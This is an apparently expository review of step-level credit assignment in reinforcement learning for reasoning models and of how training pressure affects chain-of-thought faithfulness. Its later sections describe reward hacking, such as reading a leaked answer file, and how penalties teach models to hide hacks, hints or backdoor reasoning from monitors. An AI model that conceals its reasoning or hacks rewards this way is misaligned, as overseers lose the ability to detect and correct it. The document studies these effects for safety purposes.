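In *Beyond Uniform Credit*, Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026) replace one span of reasoning in a finished rollout with placeholder tokens and measure how far the log-probability of the model's own answer falls. They find spans by searching for equations, calculations and sentence boundaries, and test up to ten per rollout.

The trainer then rescales the scores within each rollout so that the least important span gets a weight of 0.5 and the most important gets 4. Text outside the spans gets a weight of 1, and the final answer gets 1.5. The trainer multiplies the ordinary advantage by these weights, so important spans get more credit when the answer is right and more blame when it is wrong.

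In failed rollouts, that makes the method very different from step gain. In the rollout that ended at 42, the model needed the correct multiplication to reach that answer, so masking the multiplication would make 42 less likely. The multiplication's blame could therefore grow from −1 to as much as −4, although its step gain was +0.3. The researchers found that importance scores were nearly the same in right and wrong rollouts, and concluded that the scores mainly measure how the answer depends on the text, not whether the text is correct.

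The researchers used GSM8K to train small adapters for three models, running each setting with three random seeds. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO with uniform credit. They predicted that measured weights would do best, inverted weights worst, and uniform and random weights in between.

| Weights, GSM8K accuracy, % | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured importance | 84.3 | 86.7 | 78.9 |
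| Uniform | 83.4 | 85.6 | 78.2 |
| Random | 82.5 | 85.8 | 78.1 |
| Inverted | 81.9 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The prediction about the best and worst weights held for all three models. But the gains over uniform credit were only about a point, and at the end of training only the gain on Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant. Random weights also average more than 1, so larger updates probably don't explain the gains.

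The runs had the same number of training steps, but the weighted runs used more compute because masking made them 32% to 74% slower. The researchers argue that faster learning can make up for the slowdown, since the weighted runs reached the baseline's final accuracy after 100 to 225 of the 500 steps. But the baseline may also have come close to that accuracy long before it finished, so a fair test would compare both methods after equal time.

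They also expected smaller gains on code, where many parts of a program have to be right at once. On the MBPP+ benchmark, the best result was 53.7% with measured weights and 54.2% with uniform ones. This fits the prediction, but they designed the span search for arithmetic and it would miss loops and conditionals, so the experiment can't show whether the principle failed or only the search.

In a separate analysis of 13,737 spans, calculation chains made up 28% of the most important spans and 2.5% of the unimportant ones. The analysis also found that 3.5% of the spans were distracting, meaning that masking them made the answer more likely. Wrong rollouts supplied 76% of the distracting spans but 83% of all spans, so distracting spans were slightly less common in wrong rollouts than in correct ones. The 76% figure therefore doesn't support the link that Khandoga and colleagues suggest between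 redundant reasoning and failure.

### Redistributing the reward with a reference solution

RREDCoT, the method of Ielanskyi and colleagues, looks at the likelihood of a worked solution as well as the answer. It first splits the trace at markers such as line breaks, then merges neighboring pieces with little uncertainty until it has a manageable number of segments. At each boundary it calculates the probability of a reference answer and of a reference solution. The share of the reward for segment *t* depends on how much both changed:

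$$\sigma_t \;\propto\; \Delta_t\, p(\text{reference answer}) + \Delta_t\, p(\text{reference solution})$$

The first term reflects how well the model would do if it answered immediately, and the second approximates how well it might do by reasoning further. A line such as "First find the price before the discount" may barely change the probability of answering 30 immediately, but it makes a solution that starts with 12 × 3 = 36 more likely. RREDCoT can therefore credit a good plan before the model has carried it out, which a forced-answer test can't do.

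This method can give too little credit to a good step if it leads to a correct solution that differs from the reference. In the pen problem, a model could notice that 6 dollars is the price of two pens and calculate 10 × 3 = 30. That step is good, but it makes the reference solution less likely, so it could get little or even negative credit. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates may be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions, but they assume that this is rare.

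They trained Qwen3-4B Instruct for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with traces of up to 25,000 tokens:

| Accuracy, % | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.2 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.9 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 26.7 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| Minerva | 90.6 | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT beat GRPO on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.9 to 5.8 points. It also used up to twice the compute, so GRPO might have closed some of that gap with the same budget. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which is fair. The GRPO run scored answers with a checker, while the RREDCoT run seems to have used the probability of the reference answer, so some of the difference may come from how answers were scored.

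The normalization also breaks the researchers' own condition that the shares sum to 1, because in this experiment they divided each change by the sum of the absolute changes. For example, changes of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 give shares that add up to 0.6. A rollout with some harmful segments therefore has less influence on the update than one in which every segment helped.

In a smaller experiment that used the model's own answer instead of the reference answer, RREDCoT beat existing GRPO-trained models on three of five benchmarks and lost on two. This version is less useful for finding good steps because a step that leads towards a wrong answer looks just as important as one that leads towards the right answer.

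RREDCoT is more convincing as a lower-compute substitute for sampling. It took about 0.3 GPU-hours on the traces that took 80 GPU-hours to sample. Its estimates also agreed with the sampled values better than a leave-one-out method did, especially late in the trace. The researchers also argue that weighting tokens by leave-one-out scores is redundant, because those scores closely track the size of the gradients that training already uses. This finding and Khandoga and colleagues' results seem to conflict but could both be right, because the leave-one-out test here measured each segment's effect on all the later text, while Khandoga and colleagues measured the effect on the answer.

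### Checks, repeated steps and unnecessary reasoning

A useful check, a repeated step and an answer the model already knows are difficult for these methods in different ways.

| Estimate | Check that confirms a right result | Two steps with the same information | Answer the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Zero | Credit for the first | About zero for every step |
| MIG | No gain | Gain for the first | Tiny gains, which the trainer scales up |
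| Masking | Low weight | Low weight for both | Tiny differences, which the trainer scales up |
| RREDCoT | About zero | Credit for the first | Tiny changes, which the trainer scales up |

VinePPO can teach a model to check its results, even though a check that only confirms a right result gets zero credit. Suppose the model's result is wrong in 10% of rollouts, it checks half the time, and a check always fixes the mistake. After a wrong result, starting a check raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%, a gain of 0.5. Since 10% of results are wrong, checking earns 0.05 on average, so the model learns to do it more often.

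MIG can give no reward to a check that corrects the answer. If the model finds the correct answer, 30, then switches to 42 and later catches the error, the likelihood of the correct answer only returns to its earlier peak. The check therefore adds nothing to the MIG total, and only the outcome reward favors making the correction. Khandoga and colleagues say that their method may also miss error checking, because the corrected result can support the answer without the check. Their training still reinforces such a check in successful rollouts, but with a lower weight.

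Repeated information is mainly a problem for masking. If the model writes 12 × 3 = 36 and then "The pens come to 36 dollars", hiding either line leaves 36 in the other, so both seem unnecessary. In Khandoga and colleagues' example, a word problem about a buffet with 36 dishes, the lowest-scoring step was the final calculation, 36 − 10 + 2 = 28. The researchers suggest that this step was mechanical once the model had the other numbers, but repetition may explain the low score, since the next line also stated that the answer was 28. Methods that score steps from left to right avoid this problem by crediting whichever line came first.

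If the model can answer from the question alone, VinePPO gives almost no credit to any step. This seems right, but it also leaves vestigial reasoning in place. The other three methods rescale their scores within a rollout or a group, which can turn tiny differences into large ones. In masking, for example, the top-ranked span gets a weight of 4 even if hiding it hardly affects the answer. Requiring a minimum raw effect would help, and trainers could easily add this requirement.

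Crediting steps by their effect on the answer also reinforces any shortcut that works. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem until it opens a leaked answer file, which raises the chance to 100%. VinePPO would give +0.5 to the step that opens the file and zero to the calculations after it. It wouldn't reward calculations that hide the shortcut, as a reviewer who reads only the solution would, but it would train the model to open the file. None of the four papers tested how its method affects this kind of reward hacking or the honesty of the written reasoning.

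## Training experiments that mask or penalise redundant and unreliable steps

Methods that credit a step for its effect on the answer mainly aim to improve accuracy and often leave padding in place. Other researchers have used similar scores to shorten reasoning. Their experiments are the closest existing tests of Dietz's first approach, although none uses a judge to identify irrelevant steps.

### Masking by confidence

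Developers who train models to be concise often use a much lower token limit than the models had before. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, tested the effect of the limit alone. They took DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model trained with limits of up to 24,000 tokens, and trained it further with GRPO, using an outcome reward and a limit of 4,000 tokens. The reward did not depend on length, yet the average response on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,118 tokens to 3,775.

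Accuracy became unstable later in training, and the researchers suspect truncation. They took responses written under an 8,000-token limit and cut them to 4,000 tokens, after which 29% of the correct ones failed the answer check. Most of the failed responses had lost only the final answer or the closing lines. GRPO penalizes the correct reasoning in such responses.

Their method, Step-level Advantage Selection (SAS), splits the reasoning at blank lines and scores each step by the model's own confidence:

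$$c_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{step } j}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The confidence *c*ⱼ of step *j* is the average log-probability of its *n*ⱼ tokens, with each token *a*ₜ conditioned on its context *s*ₜ. The method sets the advantage to zero for the 30% of steps with the lowest confidence in correct rollouts and the 30% with the highest confidence in failed rollouts. All other steps keep their GRPO advantage.

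Suppose half of the rollouts on the pen problem succeed, and SAS masks one step in three:

| Rollout | Step | Confidence | GRPO | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 × 3 = 36 | −0.1 | +1 | +1 |
| | Pencils are usually cheaper than pens | −0.9 | +1 | 0 |
| | 36 − 6 = 30 | −0.2 | +1 | +1 |
| Cut off before the answer | 12 × 3 = 36 | −0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| | Is the discount for each pen? | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
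| | No, it comes off the whole bill | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

The multiplication keeps its credit in the successful rollout and isn't penalised in the other. The last line is also correct but still gets −1. SAS could also leave a mistake unpenalised, such as the wrong addition in the rollout that ended at 42, if the model wrote that line more confidently than the multiplication.

SAS suppresses low-confidence steps because it treats correct and failed rollouts differently. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the suppression to the positive advantages of the other steps in a correct rollout, but a token competes with the other tokens the model could have written at that point, not with later steps. A step that is always among the least confident gets 0 in correct rollouts and −1 in failed ones, an average of −0.5, as the pencil remark did when a mask covered only correct rollouts. A step that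 is always among the most confident gets +1 and 0, an average of +0.5. SAS therefore penalizes hesitant text and rewards confident text, even though it only replaces some advantages with zero. In the two-wordings calculation, the same combination of masks favored whichever wording the reviewer preferred.

This could teach a model to sound sure of itself. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, stayed higher with SAS than with GRPO alone, which suggests that the effect was not extreme. The researchers did not test whether the model still expressed doubt when it had reason to.

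| Training with a 4,000-token limit | Accuracy, five benchmarks | Accuracy without AIME24 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 57.0 | 5,118 |
| GRPO | 53.6 | 57.3 | 3,775 |
| SAS | 54.5 | 58.2 | 3,407 |
| SAS, correct rollouts only | 53.9 | 58.3 | 3,366 |
| SAS, random steps | 53.4 | 57.4 | 3,455 |
| SAS, single tokens instead of steps | 53.5 | 57.8 | 3,439 |

SAS was 0.9 points more accurate than GRPO and used 10% fewer tokens. The limit alone accounted for 1,343 tokens of the 1,711-token reduction from the original model. Masking random steps shortened responses almost as much as SAS did, so the confidence score seems to matter more for accuracy than for length.

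The evidence for better accuracy is weak. The benefit of shielding failed rollouts comes entirely from AIME24, a set of 30 problems that the researchers also used to choose which checkpoint to report. They tried masking 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the steps, and only 30% gave higher accuracy than GRPO. The reduction in length is more reliable, since it appeared at every setting.

On three general reasoning benchmarks, SAS reached 38.3% accuracy, compared with 37.4% before training and 36.6% for GRPO. SAS used slightly more tokens than GRPO on these benchmarks, which suggests GRPO compressed the reasoning too far.

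To check whether confidence reflects quality, the researchers compared it with the scores of a process reward model. The two rankings agreed closely, with an nDCG of 0.90 out of 1. But nDCG can be high even for a random order if most steps have similar scores, and the researchers don't report a random baseline. The main practical advantage of confidence is that the trainer already has the log-probabilities needed to compute it, and SAS made each training step only 17% slower.

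### Penalizing steps that add little

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used an explicit length penalty. Their method, SWAP, takes the median length of the correct rollouts for a problem as its target, so harder problems get a longer target. A rollout of length *L* above the target receives a total penalty *P*, which SWAP divides among its steps:

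$$P=\lambda\,\frac{L-L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}},\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}},\qquad r_k=\Delta_k-P\,w_k$$

Here *g*ₖ is the change in the correct answer's log-likelihood across step *k*, and Δₖ is the gain over its previous record, calculated exactly as in MIG. Steps with a small or negative *g*ₖ take most of the penalty. The constant λ is 1 in the experiments, so a rollout 50% longer than the target has a penalty of 0.5. With the log-likelihoods from the MIG example and τ = 1, SWAP would score the four steps as follows:

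| Step | *g*ₖ | Δₖ | Share of penalty | Step reward | Final credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 3 = 36 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 15% | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Pencil remark | −0.3 | 0 | 46% | −0.23 | 0.80 |
| "The pens come to 36 dollars" | +0.2 | 0 | 28% | −0.14 | 1.11 |
| 36 − 6 = 30 | +1.2 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.05 | 1.38 |

To get the final credit, the trainer normalizes the step rewards over the problem's correct rollouts. For each step, it sums the normalized rewards from that step onward, multiplies the sum by 0.3, and adds the outcome advantage. The last column assumes an outcome advantage of +1 and similar step rewards in the other correct rollouts.

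The pencil remark still gets positive credit, though less than the other steps. The multiplication gets less credit than the sentence that repeats its result, because its credit includes the penalties on the two steps after it. If every rollout were correct, the outcome advantage would be zero and the remark would get −0.20. SWAP can therefore shorten solutions to problems that the model always solves. SAS has no effect on those problems, because all the advantages are already zero.

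Li and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On five mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 66.8%, while its average response fell from 8,283 tokens to 4,072. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more, and the researchers used it to compare different penalties:

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Accuracy, % | Tokens |
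|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 9,775 |
| Outcome reward, penalty on the whole rollout | 48.6 | 4,251 |
| Outcome and step rewards, no length penalty | 52.5 | 5,726 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty per step | 49.1 | 2,250 |
| The same, with *P* divided evenly | 53.4 | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4 | 3,486 |

Dividing the penalty according to contribution used 25% fewer tokens than dividing it evenly, at the same accuracy. This is good evidence that a likelihood score can direct a length penalty at text the model doesn't need. Most of the gains over the original model came without a length penalty, though, with accuracy already at 52.5% and responses 41% shorter.

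SWAP's steps are about 350 tokens long, so the whole pen solution would be a single step. A useless sentence in a useful step therefore gets the same credit as the rest of the step. With steps of 150 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 83.6%.

### Rewarding changes in accuracy

Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, measured each step's effect by sampling. Their method, VSRM, splits the reasoning at sentences containing words such as "wait", "so" and "however". After each step, it ends the reasoning and has the model write five answers. VSRM can undervalue a good plan because it forces an immediate answer, whereas VinePPO lets the model continue reasoning.

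If *A*ᵢ is the share of correct answers after step *i*, the change across that step is *d*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ₋₁. Most steps leave the share unchanged, so VSRM looks up to four steps ahead for the next change:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}d_i & \text{if } d_i\neq 0\\ 0.7^{\,q}\,d_{i+q} & \text{if the next change comes } q\le 4 \text{ steps later}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the model answers the pen problem correctly 20% of the time without reasoning, 40% after the multiplication, 40% after the pencil remark and 100% after the subtraction. The multiplication gets a reward of 0.2 and the subtraction 0.6. The pencil remark gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, more than twice as much as the multiplication, only because it comes right before the subtraction. The lookahead can reward a plan that prepares for a later calculation, but it doesn't distinguish such a plan from filler. If the next change were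 a fall in accuracy, the remark would get a negative reward in the same way.

The lookahead nevertheless made the reasoning shorter. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model that Li and colleagues used, ordinary PPO reduced the average response on six benchmarks from 9,127 tokens to 7,675. Step rewards without the lookahead reduced it to 5,820, and the full method to 4,502. Yue and colleagues credit the denser feedback, but their experiments don't show why the filler that the rule rewards didn't become more common. Adding a length penalty to the outcome reward lengthened responses to 5,004 tokens and made them slightly less accurate.

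The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 look for solutions in which the model got stuck on a simple point. It found 312 among the distilled model's 500 solutions before training and 126 afterwards. They treat these counts as rough because DeepSeek-R1 missed some of the useless steps they found by hand.

| Method | Starting model | Accuracy, % | Tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 52.4 → 54.5 | 5,118 → 3,407 | 33% |
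| VSRM | DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 53.5 → 53.2 | 5,981 → 4,331 | 28% |
| VSRM | Distilled, 1.5B | 45.7 → 46.2 | 9,127 → 4,502 | 51% |
| SWAP | Distilled, 1.5B | 47.7 → 53.4 | 9,775 → 3,486 | 64% |
| VSRM | Distilled, 7B | 60.1 → 59.9 | 7,486 → 4,258 | 43% |
| SWAP | Distilled, 7B | 64.2 → 66.8 | 8,283 → 4,072 | 51% |

The papers use different benchmarks and token limits in testing. Wang and colleagues allowed 8,000 tokens per response, and the original DeepScaleR scored 33.8% on AIME24 while SAS scored 39.8%. Yue and colleagues allowed 20,000 tokens, and the original model scored 40.7%. Some of SAS's apparent gain may therefore come from fitting more answers within the 8,000-token limit.

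### When a saved step was a useful check

Masks and penalties affect checking differently. In the earlier example, the first result is wrong in 10% of rollouts, and the model checks half the time, fixing any error it finds. The average reward is 0.95. If the trainer subtracts that average, rollouts with a check average +0.05 and those without average −0.05.

If a mask removes the credit for the check, checking gets 0 and not checking still gets −0.05, so the incentive to check is halved but remains. A penalty of more than 0.1 on each check reverses the incentive, and the model learns to skip a step that would have raised its accuracy from 90% to 100%. If only 1% of first results were wrong, a penalty of just over 0.01 would be enough.

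The scores used in SAS, SWAP and VSRM all tend to undervalue checks. Wang and colleagues include self-doubt and repeated verification among the low-confidence steps that SAS should mask. A check that confirms a correct result hardly changes the answer's likelihood, so SWAP gives it a large share of the penalty. VSRM gives it no reward unless accuracy changes soon afterwards.

When Li and colleagues raised the weight on step rewards above about 0.4, accuracy on AIME24 and AIME25 fell sharply. They concluded that training with such a strong penalty had begun to remove essential steps. They did not examine which steps disappeared, so these could have been checks, calculations or attempts at another method. VSRM seems to have done less damage. The model trained with it still solved more problems when given more attempts, improving at about the same rate as the original model, and its solutions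 still contained some reflection.

### Masks for a coding agent

In agent training, simple rules can sometimes identify a bad step. In *SWE-MeM*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to manage its own memory by replacing old parts of its history with summaries. A run can fix the bug even if the agent made a badly formatted tool call, and standard GRPO would reinforce that call along with every other step.

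In successful runs, SWE-MeM masks:

- invalid tool calls and repetitive text
- summaries that remove too much or too little, cover too few steps, or don't match the steps they replace
- summaries that the agent made only when its context was nearly full.

If a run fails because the agent ran out of context without ever summarising, only the steps where the agent should have acted receive the penalty, and all other steps get zero.

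Training still penalizes invalid calls in most failed runs, so it discourages them on average, just as SAS discourages hesitant steps. That seems harmless here, because a program can reliably recognize a malformed call and the agent has no good reason to make one.

The trainer also divides each run's total by its number of unmasked tokens. This concentrates the full penalty for an overflow failure on a few decisions, which works well only if the rule selects the right ones.

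After imitation training, reinforcement learning with these masks raised the share of solved problems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, from 41.6% to 43.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 60.2% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model's token use stayed at 0.91 million per problem. The new training also beat standard GRPO, but it both added the masks and changed how the trainer averages the loss, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the masks contributed.

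### Effects beyond accuracy and length

None of these four papers measured faithfulness or monitorability. The nearest evidence comes from methods that push models to shorten the whole response.

*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such methods can change behavior that mathematics tests don't cover. L1, which trains a model to meet a length target in its prompt, lowered the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B handled safely from 68.8% to 58.8%, but raised the model's accuracy on multilingual questions from 65.9% to 68.2%. L1 lowered the safety score of a 7-billion-parameter distilled model by less than two points, so the effect depends on the model.

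Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, measured both properties after training three models with three kinds of length pressure. To measure faithfulness, they had other models predict the trained model's answer to a related question, with and without its reasoning on the original one:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

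The *a* terms are the predictors' accuracies, so NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides. It fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. With L1, Olmo3-7B's reasoning became about 70% shorter and its NSG fell from 38% to about 21%. NSG fell mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which makes them harder to predict however good the reasoning is. But with another method, Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 65% shorter and its NSG rose from 30% to 33%.

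To test monitorability, the researchers added misleading cues to questions, such as a claim that most doctors choose a particular wrong answer. A monitor read the reasoning to detect whether the cue had changed the model's answer. Detection remained mostly intact, but it fell sharply on medical questions at the smallest length target. For Qwen3-4B, the detection score dropped from 0.87 to 0.62. Some shortened traces omitted the cue, and others mentioned it only as agreeing with a medical argument.

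Penalties on individual steps could harm monitoring more than pressure on total length. Suppose a model writes "Most doctors would choose D", then works out that the answer is B. The first sentence probably makes B less likely, so SWAP would give it a large share of any penalty, even though it is the only sentence that reveals the cue to a monitor. Ordinary mathematics problems contain few such cues, so the risk would be greater if developers used these penalties on other tasks.

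## Training experiments that penalise what the reasoning says

A penalty on weak steps can remove a revealing sentence by accident, but a developer can also penalise such sentences deliberately. If a coding model writes that it will make the tests pass without fixing the bug, an obvious response is to lower its reward for writing that, in the hope that it stops cheating.

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of penalising what a model's reasoning says, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They first used GPT-4o to monitor another model for reward hacking in coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cases of two widespread hacks when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

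The researchers then trained another model and penalised it whenever the monitor found signs of hacking in its reasoning. A little of this training made the model more capable, and it hacked no more than a model trained without the penalty. With more training, the model still hacked at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

A small example suggests why the effect of the penalty could change over time. Suppose a hack always earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns the same reward 30% of the time, and mentioning a hack in the reasoning reduces the reward by 0.8. Open hacking then earns 0.2, honest work earns 0.3 on average, and unmentioned hacking earns 1. If the model almost never hacks without mentioning it at first, training mainly favors honest work over open hacking. Once unmentioned hacking appears in enough rollouts, training strongly favors it.

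Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning, even if this makes their models slightly weaker or more expensive to run. This advice is harder to follow than it sounds, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later found that they had accidentally graded some reasoning.

### When the two rewards conflict

Safety researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework in 2026 for predicting which rewards will do this kind of damage. They split the total reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final output, and a reasoning reward, which depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The output reward shapes the model's computation, because the model has to do whatever produces a high-scoring answer. The reasoning reward shapes the text, so the researchers ask whether text that scores well can also describe that computation truthfully.

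| Relation | Test | Example of a reasoning reward | Predicted monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | High-scoring text can't describe the computation the output reward needs | Penalize any mention of cheating when cheating passes the tests | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some high-scoring text can describe it | Reward writing in capital letters | Stays the same |
| Aligned | High-scoring text makes the model do computation that improves the answer | Reward logically sound steps | Improves |

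The researchers tested the framework on two tasks: putting a backdoor, or hidden flaw, into code and tracking a series of coin flips. They classified pairs of rewards before training and then measured monitorability, meaning how well a monitor could detect reasoning about the backdoor or the coin. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. These results support the first two predictions, but staying high is a weaker result than the improvement predicted for aligned rewards.

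Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize. The researchers think this is because models start with a strong tendency to reason openly, which would explain why models in some earlier experiments didn't hide their reasoning even when they had an incentive to.

The same kind of reward can fall into different categories. In the coin task, a length penalty was in conflict because it forced abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with confidence. A mild length penalty on the pen problem would be orthogonal, since the model could drop the pencil remark and keep both calculations. This fits Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that monitoring suffered mainly at the smallest length target.

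The framework assumes that the reasoning is transparent before training, that the important computation happens in the written text, and that the output reward affects only the computation. Experiments that penalise the answer cast doubt on the last assumption.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

Penalising only bad outputs, a natural plan after the OpenAI result, can still change what the reasoning says. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles about which objects activate a detector, and penalised the word "detector" in its answers. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, which the penalty never checked, and in some runs it disappeared. The researchers called this effect feedback spillover.

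Most of the same researchers developed the idea in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference by Drori, Marks and colleagues. Their explanation starts from the policy gradient. For a question *x*, reasoning *z* and answer *y*, the log-probability of a rollout has two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z,y \mid x)=\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)+\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)$$

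Call the gradients of these parts *g*_z and *g*_y. If the reward is a task reward plus a negative penalty on the answer, one rollout contributes

$$(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{pen}})(g_z+g_y)= r_{\text{task}}\,g_z+r_{\text{pen}}\,g_z+(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{pen}})\,g_y$$

The term *r*_pen *g*_z applies the penalty to the reasoning tokens. It would average to zero if the reasoning had no influence on whether the answer was penalized, but answers tend to repeat what the reasoning said. Training therefore favors reasoning that leads to unpenalized answers, an effect called conditional spillover.

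Suppose the model solves the pen problem by reading the answer from a leaked file. Every answer is correct and earns a reward of 1, but half of the reasoning traces mention the file, and each trace that does reduces the reward by 0.5.

| Reasoning | Answers that mention the file | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the file | 80% | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| Doesn't mention it | 20% | 0.9 | +0.15 |

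The model learns not to mention the file in its reasoning. Training doesn't discourage reading the file, because every rollout in the example uses it.

The last term of the update can also change the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both texts. For a small learning rate η, the penalty's part of that term changes the log-probability of a reasoning token *a* by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a)\approx \eta\, r_{\text{pen}}\,(g_a\cdot g_y)$$

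where *g*ₐ is that token's own gradient. The dot product is positive if making the answer more likely would also make the reasoning token more likely, and that is plausible for the word "file" in both places. Since the penalty is negative, the word becomes rarer in the reasoning too. The researchers call this parametric spillover. It would occur even if the trainer masked every reasoning token, so a credit mask can't fully protect the reasoning.

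### Separate models and reward targeting

Each mechanism has its own remedy. To stop parametric spillover, a developer can use one model (the mind) to write the reasoning and another (the face) to write the answer, an approach adapted from a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo. A penalty on the answer then can't change the mind's parameters through the answer tokens. But if the mind still learns from the total reward, conditional spillover remains.

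Reward targeting removes the conditional term and leaves the rest:

$$r_{\text{task}}\,g_z+(r_{\text{task}}+r_{\text{pen}})\,g_y$$

Reward targeting trains the reasoning tokens only on the task reward and the answer tokens on both rewards. In the leaked-file example, both kinds of reasoning receive a task reward of 1, so their advantages become zero. Reward targeting alone doesn't prevent spillover through shared parameters.

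| Training method | Penalty in the reasoning tokens' update | Answer update changes the model that writes the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Separate models | Yes | No |
| Reward targeting | No | Yes |
| Both remedies | No | No |

According to a comment on the research note, the combination reinforces the mind only for completing the task. Neither remedy makes the model's answers more honest, since the face still learns not to mention the file, so the remedies help only if someone reads the reasoning. Separate models also take more compute. They made training runs 30% longer in the early experiments, although the researchers had not tried to make them efficient.

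### What happened in three environments

Drori and colleagues tested the penalty and the remedies in three environments, averaging ten runs of each setting. They also ran the penalty's check on the reasoning to measure it, but did not train on the result.

In the first environment, an 8-billion-parameter model had a text puzzle and a computer terminal, and had to submit its answer to a Python script. The researchers randomized the correct answer, so the only reliable way to succeed was to read it from the script. One penalty targeted the word "verifier" in the output, and another used a judge to detect any mention of reading the script's code.

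In the second environment, a 14-billion-parameter model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized if its output contained the fully expanded derivative. In the third, a 4-billion-parameter model answered questions whose correct answers were randomized, so it could know them only from a hint, such as a professor's opinion. A judge penalized outputs that mentioned the hint.

| Environment | Reasoning under the penalty | Result with both remedies |
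|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Mentioned reading the answer less often, though the model nearly always submitted it | No spillover, high training reward |
| Polynomial | No longer contained the expanded derivative | Most expanded derivatives returned, same training reward |
| Hints | Mentioned the hint much less often, though the model still used it | Mentions about as common as without a penalty, training reward near zero |

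The terminal results are the clearest case of hidden behavior, but the setup is artificial. In a comment on the research note, which reported an earlier version with a smaller model, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah said that the hack needed little or no reasoning, there was only one task, the penalty came close to grading the reasoning itself, and the model could earn a reward only by cheating. The share of rollouts that passed had also fallen by 11 percentage points with the judge penalty. Shah suggested that such penalties might be uncompetitive, or might actually reduce the bad behavior.

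One of the note's authors agreed with the caveats but reported a run four times as long. In that run, the judge's score for the reasoning was 0.05, compared with about 0.13 in the shorter runs and 0.32 without a penalty. 87% of rollouts passed, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs. So hiding the hack doesn't seem to require a lasting loss of performance, though this was only one run.

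Another commenter, Tomek Korbak, noted that a penalty on one word might simply make that word less likely everywhere. The judge runs suggest a broader effect, because the judge penalized a topic rather than a particular word.

The polynomial experiment shows spillover but not concealment. A commenter pointed out that the "bad behavior" is writing the expanded derivative, so if that text is missing, the behavior hasn't happened. The researchers agreed and clarified this in the revised paper. The prompt included examples of the product rule, a different method that doesn't need the expansion. The penalty on the answer still greatly changed how the model reasoned, which could matter to a developer who wanted to leave the reasoning alone.

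The hint experiment limits what the researchers can claim for their remedies, because neither remedy, alone or combined with the other, produced both open reasoning and a high reward. The paper's abstract describes a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in monitorability or task performance with no loss in the other. Their post about the paper, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, more accurately claims comparable or better task performance in only two of the three settings. In the hint environment, each remedy alone preserved mentions of the hint but lowered the training reward, and using both brought the reward close to zero. The model could have stopped answering correctly, or it could have answered correctly while the penalty cancelled the reward.

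All three environments let the model leave something out of its reasoning and still do the task. The researchers therefore see no conflict between their results and earlier evidence that models struggle to hide reasoning they need. Text that no longer affects the answer, such as vestigial reasoning, should be especially easy for a penalty to change.

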